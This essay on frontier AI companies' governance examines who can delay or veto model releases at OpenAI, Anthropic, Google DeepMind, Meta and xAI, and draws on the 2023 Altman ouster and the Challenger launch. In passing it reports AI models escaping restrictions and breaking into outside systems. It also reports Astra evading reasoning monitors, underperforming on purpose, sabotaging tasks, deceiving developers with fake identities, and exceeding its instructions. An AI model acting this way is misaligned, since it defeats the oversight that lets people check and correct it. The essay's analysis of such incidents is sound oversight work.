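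Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay didn't take a finished product away from customers, and it may have saved money while short-term computing was expensive.

The hold on releases is a harder test, because customers pay for released models. Its cost will depend on whether Anthropic has a finished model waiting and how long the filters take. The hold will cost nothing if the next model would not have been ready before the filters.

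Readers of the online forum LessWrong argued over whether the training delay was real. Commenting on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using such a public statement as cover. Both comments are guesses. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic without seeing the schedule it had before it decided to wait.

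RogerDearnaley, another commenter, wrote that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, and that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait without falling further behind its main American rival. That would fit a pattern in which each company is more willing to slow down when the other does, though Amodei did not give OpenAI's delay as a reason.

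A delay can be expensive for a company without making the public much safer. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than this estimate.

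The same forecasters expect a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models. They estimate that if the company kept this up while AI took over more of AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Unlike a single late start, the wait applies to each new model, so its delays add up.

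These estimates measure only time, but a delay can help in other ways. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the public benefits even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. The estimates also don't measure how much the delay cost Anthropic. They do show that we can't judge the safety value of a pause by its length.

### Leaks and announcements

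Reporters are more likely to hear about a rushed review than one that went well, because people who object have a reason to talk. Companies seldom mention the shortcuts they take, though they do announce their pauses. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update is an exception, but millions of people could already see that something was wrong with the model. Most reviews are never made public, either by leaks or by company announcements.

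Outsiders cannot work out how often companies rush releases, because they don't know what share of rushed decisions leak. If a company made 100 release decisions, outsiders would hear about five rushed ones whether it rushed 10 and half of those leaked, or rushed 50 and a tenth of those leaked.

All the rushed launches discussed here were OpenAI's, which may partly reflect how much more we know about that company. Its former directors and employees testified under oath in a lawsuit, and several people who left have spoken publicly. The lack of similar stories about Anthropic or Google DeepMind is only weak evidence that they behave better.

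The dates of the known cases are also misleading, because companies announce a pause within days or weeks, while a shortcut may take years to come out. McCauley's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo reached the jury two and a half years after she left the board. If a company rushed a review this autumn, we may not hear of it until 2028 or later. The known shortcuts come from 2025 and earlier, and the expensive acts of restraint all come from 2026. Companies may have become more careful as their models became more dangerous, which would fit Fudenberg and Koh's finding that danger can slow down a race, but the delay in discovering shortcuts could produce the same pattern.

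### Restraint before and after incidents

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to expect that another one would bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. It would now bear more of the harm from a further mistake, so even a company interested only in profit might have slowed down. Restraint before anything has gone wrong in public is better evidence that a company cares about harm to others.

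| Restraint in 2026 | What stopped | Incident beforehand | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April to June | General release of Mythos | Only inside the company | Most had to wait for a finished model |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Attack on Hugging Face | Possible delay to later models |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, testing and tool use of its best models | Agent reached the internet | None at the time |
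| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | None, according to Amodei | Possible delay to a later model |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | General release of new frontier models | Not specified | Depends on whether a model is ready |

Both of OpenAI's pauses came after its own models had escaped their restrictions. The company may have paused to protect itself, but an escape is also new evidence of danger, so a company that cared only about safety would have paused too. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motive.

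Anthropic's November delay looks more like a precaution, but it also followed incidents. After disclosing in the summer that its models had broken into outside systems, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and stopped nonessential training, Beijing Business Today reported. Amodei said no incident caused the delay, which can be true even if the earlier incidents had made everyone at Anthropic more cautious. The restriction of Mythos is therefore the clearest case of a company holding back a finished product before public harm, but one case can't establish a pattern.

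### What would count against the concern

If commercial pressure affects safety decisions, a company whose testers raise serious doubts should be less likely to delay a release when delay is expensive than when it is cheap, given equally serious doubts. A few pauses or rushed reviews aren't enough to settle the question, since commercial pressure could affect these decisions without determining every release.

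One way to test whether commercial pressure has changed safety decisions is to compare releases that would be cheap to delay with releases that would be expensive to delay. Suppose testers object to ten of each. If the company delays eight of the cheap ones but only three of the expensive ones, commercial pressure probably influenced its decisions. If it delays eight of each, there is much less reason to think so. There are too few known cases to make this comparison, and they don't all fit the pattern that commercial pressure would produce. OpenAI launched the sycophantic update when waiting would have cost little, while Anthropic withheld Mythos when waiting could have cost a lot.

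A company could make the comparison possible by publishing, perhaps a year later, how many releases its testers had objected to, how serious the objections were, and what it then decided. But the releases that cost the most to delay may also be the ones that help the public most, which could give a company good reasons to go ahead with them more often. So outside experts would have to judge a sample of the decisions on their merits.

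If organizations without investors rushed just as often, that would also count against the concern. OpenAI's history is an imperfect test of this. A nonprofit board formally controlled the company during all of its rushed launches described here, from the Microsoft test to the sycophantic update. Nonprofit control did not prevent the haste, which can be taken as a reason to doubt that profit is the problem. But the business under that board already had investors, customers and rivals, and McCauley complained that the board could not rely on what its chief executive told it.

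## What it takes to be able to stop a release

The argument's fourth premise is that the people who decide on releases answer to people who lose money when a release is delayed, above all investors. Testing this premise requires finding out who can appoint, pay and dismiss the people who decide, and whether anyone else can stop a release they want. Few of the many people who have a say before an AI company's launch can veto it.

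### Kinds of power over a release

| Power | What its holder can do | Can the chief executive release the model anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Recommend waiting | Yes |
| To delay | Hold the model for a fixed time | Yes, once the time is up |
| To block | Forbid a release that would otherwise go ahead | No |
| To approve | Withhold a consent that every release needs | No |
| To appoint or remove | Replace the people who decide | Yes, until the replacements take over |

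Only the powers to block and to approve are vetoes, and approval is a veto only if nobody else can give it instead. The two powers differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Suppose a company plans 20 releases in a year and a reviewer has time to examine five. If the reviewer can only block, the other 15 go ahead unexamined. If every release needs the reviewer's approval, the other 15 wait, which gives the company a reason to hire more reviewers or to press this one to approve faster.

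A power to delay a release can still be useful. A safety team that can hold a model for six weeks has time to run more tests and take its case to the board. But if the board isn't persuaded, the chief executive can release the model when the six weeks are over.

The power to appoint or remove directors is a slower way to stop a release. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis as saying that the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors", so trustees who disagree have to go to the effort of removing them. By then a model could have been on sale for weeks. This power mostly works in advance, by influencing directors who want to keep their seats.

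### From a formal veto to an effective one

A veto holder has to hear about a problem before the launch. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. A Business Insider report, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, instead says Toner first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the whole board had complained. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not neutral, but she and Toner agree on this point.

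A reviewer who can stop a release should not have a financial stake in it. If the reviewer owns $5 million of the company's shares and a delay lowers the share price by 4 percent, the reviewer loses $200,000. Paying the reviewer in cash instead of shares removes that loss, but it helps little if the executive who wants the release can fire the reviewer.

The same applies to the employees who supply the warnings. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but if former colleagues believe the researchers,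 the board will receive fewer warnings.

Directors also need staff of their own. A part-time director who receives a long technical report the day before a launch can do little more than read the summary, which management wrote, and ask a few questions. To find out what the summary left out, the director needs an expert who can repeat a test or talk to the people who ran it.

As the attack on Hugging Face showed, the power must also cover training, testing and internal deployment.

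Finally, a decision to block a release has to remain in force under pressure. The chief executive may appeal to the board, investors may threaten to withdraw money, and staff may leave for a rival. Opponents may also replace the person who blocked the release, or change the rules and seek approval again.

A failure of any one of these five conditions can make the veto useless. If each held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 33 percent.

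### Money and consequences

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, an October 2026 commentary for Fortune, Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, asks who can make an AI company miss its revenue target. He imagines a launch for which the company has already promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, and the finance chief sees a shortfall in the quarter's revenue. Sharma (2026) proposes three tests for such a company: authority to pause, money to sustain the pause, and consequences for bypassing the rules.

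He wants the rules to name who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release. This is good practice, but a company could meet these requirements without giving anyone a veto. If the chief executive can override a pause, the safety team can only advise, with a written record of its advice. That record would help a court or a later board, and it would make some executives more reluctant to override a pause.

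Sharma suggests that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before anyone approves the launch, including its effect on computing bills, customer contracts, cash and staff pay. If Anthropic's weekly sales would have grown by $32 million each week but stayed flat during the hold, the company would lose about $2.9 billion in sales over 13 weeks, assuming all its growth depends on the new model. On average, about $17.7 billion of its commitments would fall due in the same period whether or not it waited. Its reserves of more than $260 billion would cover both sums over ten times. A start-up with $1 billion in cash and $2 billion in bills due that quarter would run out of cash halfway through the quarter, and its board would know this when deciding whether to order the pause.

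The third test is harder to pass when the chief executive is the one who overrides a safeguard. Sharma wants bypassed safeguards to reach a board committee quickly, with a plan to correct the failure and clear penalties for unauthorized overrides. A company can discipline a product manager who launches without permission, but the board's main sanction against a chief executive who does the same is dismissal. The test therefore depends on whether the board can dismiss the chief executive and keep that decision from being reversed.

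### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. The coldest previous launch had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast was far below that.

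NASA managers attacked the recommendation from Thiokol, the booster contractor, not to launch Challenger. One said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation, over the engineers' continued objections. Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster project and was at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his boss signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

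For part of that evening, Thiokol could effectively veto the launch, because NASA's manager had said he would not go ahead without the company's agreement. Thiokol's managers held that veto, and its engineers could only advise them. McDonald's signature seemed to be required, but someone else signed instead. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' opposition.

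A public agency can rush even though it has no shareholders. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, and it had sold the shuttle to Congress and to customers as a cheap and routine way to reach space. Commercial dependence also influenced the decision through NASA's contractor, Thiokol. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

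The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Seals had also been damaged on a warm day, and the engineers could not say at exactly what temperature a joint would fail. Their evidence would have been enough to stop the launch under a rule that required proof of safety before each launch, but by their account, NASA expected them that night to prove that the launch was unsafe. AI safety teams with an odd test result they can't clearly explain are in much the same position. The burden of proof may matter more in such cases than who sits on the committee.

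### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more power on paper than Thiokol's engineers did. On November 16, 2023, four of its six directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The four were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. They announced the decision the next day, but Altman was back by November 22.

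The investors had no vote on any of this. Several venture firms had bought in that April at a $29 billion valuation, on terms that gave them a share of profits. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that they had no actual control. They still found ways to press the board, and some considered suing it. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, some also considered writing down their holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise more money and seemed intended to make the directors resign.

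The staff had more leverage than the investors. By the end of Monday, November 20, 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In it, they accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". Employees also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a valuation of $86 billion and the deal was in doubt without Altman. A stake worth $1 million at the April valuation would have sold for almost $3 million. Nobody can say how many people signed out of loyalty, for the money, or because their colleagues had.

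Microsoft made the employees' threat to quit credible by removing the risk that they would be out of work. It had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had not known the dismissal was coming. Within three days he offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any employee who wanted to follow. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others over, while denying that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

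The board also lost its own allies. Murati had supplied much of the material against Altman, but on Sunday she told a director that she planned to bring him back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, who favored a more cautious approach to AI. Murati was then the first to sign the staff letter. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Sutskever also signed, and later said he had done so to save the company from destruction.

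Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board. Trial exhibits included messages in which Altman and Nadella discussed possible new directors. On a podcast in 2024, Altman conceded that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. Musk's lawyer played the clip in court. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, Altman then pointed out that the old board had itself rehired him and appointed its successors (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). Formally he is right, since the board decided every step.

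The directors caused some of their own problems. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board, found that they had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders or holding a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilize the company. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, and Nadella said he could not get clear answers either. The board might have held out if it had had evidence ready to publish and a successor willing to defend the decision. The staff may also have been right that the dismissal was a mistake. A board that can uphold a veto under pressure, even an unpopular one, will sometimes uphold a bad one.

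### Was safety the reason?

At the time, people familiar with the board said Altman had clashed with directors, Sutskever in particular, over how fast to develop and sell AI and how to limit its harms. Many people therefore took the dismissal for an attempt to slow the company down.

The WilmerHale review contradicted this. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to OpenAI's summary, they found that the board had removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because it was worried about unsafe products, the company's finances or how fast the company was moving. They also found that the board had stated its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only this summary, which came from a committee of the new board as that board was endorsing Altman's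 return.

According to most of the 2026 testimony, trust was the main issue. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley similarly spoke of lies, resistance to oversight, complaints from senior managers and "repeated crisis events", Piedmont Exedra reported. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and told the jury he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

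Murati said most explicitly that her concern was "Sam creating chaos" rather than safety. She said he told one person one thing and another person the opposite. She had wanted him to stay as chief executive, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026). But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, notes that one of the falsehoods she described was about whether a model could skip the internal safety board. In a 2022 memo, she had also complained of constant pressure to do everything fast. She wrote that the company's most cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that, in Altman's view, it "didn't matter how we got to this number".

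These accounts are consistent if we separate a dispute about a particular danger from a dispute about oversight. No witness described a model that the board thought too dangerous to release. But directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them, so the loss of trust was a safety problem even if no director had a specific hazard in mind. The episode is therefore poor evidence that investors and staff will overturn a decision made on safety grounds. It is better evidence of what they can do to a board that has every formal power and doesn't depend on their votes.

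Blocking one release would probably provoke less resistance than firing Altman did in 2023. A three-month delay might cost an employee a few percent of the value of their shares, while the loss of Altman threatened the whole company. Microsoft would have had no reason to offer every employee a job over a delay. But if a chief executive ignored the block, the board would have to threaten to fire them, and both sides know from 2023 that a firing can be reversed.

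The fourth premise needs a small correction. OpenAI's directors were not legally accountable to investors, but they still depended on them because the company needed investors' money, Microsoft's computers and a staff paid partly in shares.

### What company law permits

In most decisions about a product, the law does not require executives to put profit first, though they sometimes suggest it does. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues over a delayed launch has to overcome that presumption. Directors can easily defend a delay as protection against lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation, and a judge will not weigh those risks again for them.

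The same rule protects directors who release a product too early. If they considered the risk and honestly judged it worth taking, a court will rarely hold them liable to shareholders for being wrong. Company law gives a board no general duty to hold back a product because it might hurt outsiders, though other laws may forbid a particular product and victims may sue the company afterward.

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a process for hearing about the risks most central to their business. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. For an AI company, dangerous capabilities would presumably count as a central risk. The duty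 therefore helps directors get timely information, which is the first condition for an effective veto, but they can still choose to launch after hearing a warning.

Company law also lets whoever elects the board replace its members, so directors who lawfully delay a model's release may still lose their seats at the next vote.

### What public benefit status adds

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's business and Anthropic both have this status, which explicitly permits directors to accept a loss for the public's sake without having to claim that it will pay off later.

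Gadinis illustrated the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that an ordinary company's directors could not have refused, even if they believed he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. But public benefit status adds much less to a release decision than it would have added to the sale of Twitter, because an ordinary board already has a great deal of freedom when deciding about a product and has the least when selling the company.

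The duty to balance is also loose. Delaware treats directors as having met it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's shares is not by itself a conflict. Suppose two boards have the same test results, and one delays its model for three months while the other releases immediately. If a sensible person could defend either choice, both boards have complied.

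Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's shares can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in spring 2026, a 2 percent stake was worth about $17 billion. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and $2 million buys about 24,000 shares at that price. Listing therefore made many more people eligible to sue at Anthropic, but they are all investors, who bear part of the cost of delaying a release. Someone whose hospital loses its records in an AI-enabled attack can't sue the directors for failing to balance her interests, because they owe her no such duty under Delaware law.

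A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a simple majority of shareholders' votes for this, unless the company's charter requires more. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". The directors may then choose the public benefit, and the people who elect them may object.

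### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company. The 2025 versions of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required staff to write a safety case for any model that reached a critical capability level. General release required "the appropriate corporate governance function" to find the case adequate. The February 2025 version listed DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council among its examples of such bodies. On paper this is a power to approve, which is stronger than a power to advise. But the councils are internal, and the framework did not protect them from being overruled by Google's executives.

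For years after Google bought the company in 2014, DeepMind's founders negotiated for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over their most powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of its votes in 2025, through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither is chief executive, but if they agreed, they could replace the board and, through it, anyone who insisted on a release. They are the closest Google has to outside veto holders, but they are also among the company's largest individual owners, so they would lose money if stopping a release hurt its revenue.

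### Meta and SpaceX

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, left release decisions to the company's leadership. After researchers had assessed a model's remaining risk, a leadership team could ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. Meta committed not to release a model in its "high" risk category until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing one in the "critical" category, but the same leaders who wanted the product would decide its category.

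Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chief executive and chairman. In 2025 he held about 61 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the shares. The other shareholders cannot remove him, so he can hold back a model for a year even if investors are impatient. A delay that took $10 billion off Meta's value would cost him about $1.3 billion. Meta's directors can object to a release he wants, but he can vote them out.

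xAI, Musk's AI company, became part of SpaceX in 2026. Its risk management framework of August 2025 made individual employees the "owners" of particular risks and set numerical targets, such as answering fewer than one in 20 requests for certain dangerous information. It did not name a committee whose approval a release required. xAI had started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. Musk runs SpaceX and controlled roughly four-fifths of its votes before it planned to sell shares to the public.

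The fourth premise is wrong as worded for Meta and SpaceX. The person who decides at each company doesn't answer to the other investors, because he can outvote them. He is also the investor with the most to lose from a delay. His votes would let him resist other shareholders' demands for speed, but they also let him overrule anyone who asks him to wait.

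## Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, Altman can't outvote everyone else at his company. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, has the formal power to halt a release even if Altman and the investors want it to go ahead. OpenAI agreed to this in writing in 2025, in a deal that also removed older limits on its investors. Outsiders know little about how the committee uses this power.

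### The nonprofit and the profit cap

Altman, Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They did not want it to need to earn a return, so its directors could have shelved a finished model without costing investors money. The directors might still have rushed to beat a rival. To address that risk, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI and to assist it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, and it has given little sign of how it would decide.

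Donors pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million, far too little for the computers and staff that OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. Someone who put in $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion, or 100 times as much, and any profit above the limits would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI justified the cap by arguing that AGI might create enormous wealth, which should benefit everyone and not just its shareholders.

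The cap also affected how much investors would lose from a delay. Suppose they could receive at most $100 billion in total. If a delay reduced OpenAI's profits for its owners from $400 billion to $390 billion, the investors would lose nothing, because the nonprofit would bear the whole loss. If it reduced those profits from $80 billion to $70 billion, the investors would lose the full $10 billion. The cap therefore weakened the pressure to hurry only if investors expected OpenAI to become extraordinarily profitable.

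Another 2019 rule, which applied regardless of OpenAI's earnings, allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to own a stake in the company. Those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

### From advice to a veto

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after the board dismissed and then reinstated the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*, Altman was one of the committee's four leaders, and its job was to make recommendations to the board. The committee could only advise, and Altman would help review his own decisions.

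That September, OpenAI turned the SSC into an oversight committee that did not include Altman. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI also promised the full board periodic briefings on safety and security. By February 2025, OpenAI said the committee could delay a major release "until safety concerns are resolved" (OpenAI, 2025). A delay with no time limit is as strong as a veto if the committee decides when its concerns have been resolved, but much weaker if management decides.

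### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that people investing such sums wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, the largest of these investors, could halve its planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

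OpenAI partly reversed course in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the original plan.

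| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit | The company's directors | The company's directors, whom the nonprofit appoints |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | Only through its safety powers and its choice of directors |
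| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

The public lost the cap on investors' profits, so investors now bear their share of every loss. If a delay costs OpenAI's owners $10 billion, shareholders other than the nonprofit lose $7.4 billion, however profitable the company becomes. The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, which left open the possibility that OpenAI would never sell it. Not For Private Gain called the end of that arrangement "a poignant loss" but judged the outcome far better than the original plan, mainly because of what the attorneys general obtained on safety.

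### The attorneys general's terms

When deciding safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director might sincerely believe that a fast release serves that mission. The director could argue that OpenAI has to stay ahead to influence how others build AI, or that its sales pay for its safety research. The rule prevents directors from using shareholders' profits as a reason, but they can still make the decision shareholders want.

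The SSC can require the company to take safety measures, including halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee's power could matter for a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI's rules on catastrophic risks did not cover.

Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted 26 percent of the shares against a removal, owners of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it. If the removal succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. Shareholders have no vote on the nonprofit's own board, so they cannot vote a member off the SSC for blocking a release.

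Other terms make it harder to change the rules after an unwelcome decision. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, merge, or create new stock that can elect directors. The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a reduction of its own rights. Because the attorneys general supervise charities, they could in principle also step in if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

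The Charter has less legal force. The company had to adopt it as the principles for carrying out the mission, but OpenAI did not write the Charter's promise to assist a safer project into the company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain says the promise would have to be in the certificate to be legally binding.

### Astra's path to release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main set of rules on catastrophic risks, a decision passes through four groups. Astra's release shows how this works.

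Staff first tested Astra's capabilities. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included those flaws, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra stayed on hold in August until they met stricter security requirements, OpenAI reported. Before employees could use Astra models widely as coding agents, the models had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

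The results of such tests go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then advises OpenAI's leadership. If the group wants another month of testing, the leadership can overrule it.

The SSC can accept the leadership's decision, ask for more evidence, require stronger safeguards or halt the release. To use that power well, it needs to know if the advisory group and the leadership disagreed, and why.

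On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and released the model two days later. OpenAI did not mention the advisory group or the SSC in the announcement. The news site InternetUA, relaying a TechCrunch story, reported that the SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra. The committee presumably approved the model, or at least chose not to stop it.

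There were arguments for and against release. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra's misbehavior could be harder to detect. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught and sometimes got away with sabotage.

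On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. These included creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. The institute's tests differed from OpenAI's, so they don't prove that the release was a mistake. But they show that a committee could miss such behavior if it saw only OpenAI's own results, which made Astra look like the company's best-behaved model so far.

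### The committee's record

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. Many other times, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answer had delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

His testimony is the best evidence that the veto works in practice. It also suggests that models normally wait for the committee's review, since otherwise a request for more data could not delay a release. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or at what cost. A six-week delay to a flagship model, with a rival about to launch, would test the veto much more than a three-day delay to a minor update, which management would have little reason to resist.

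The verdict for OpenAI left the 2025 structure in place, but it doesn't settle whether that structure protects the mission.

In late September, a day before its annual event for developers, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. In response to the cancellation, some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision.

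The cancellation is stronger evidence of restraint than OpenAI's training pauses, because it affected a product with a planned launch date. But, like those pauses, it came after embarrassing incidents. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", and OpenAI's managers may have made it before the SSC had to act. If so, they may have been careful without needing a veto, or they may have expected the committee to refuse. Outsiders can't tell which from the cancellation alone.

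### Two sets of rules

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with new laws in mind, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Breaking the newer framework can bring penalties under California law, so promises found only in the older one carry less legal weight.

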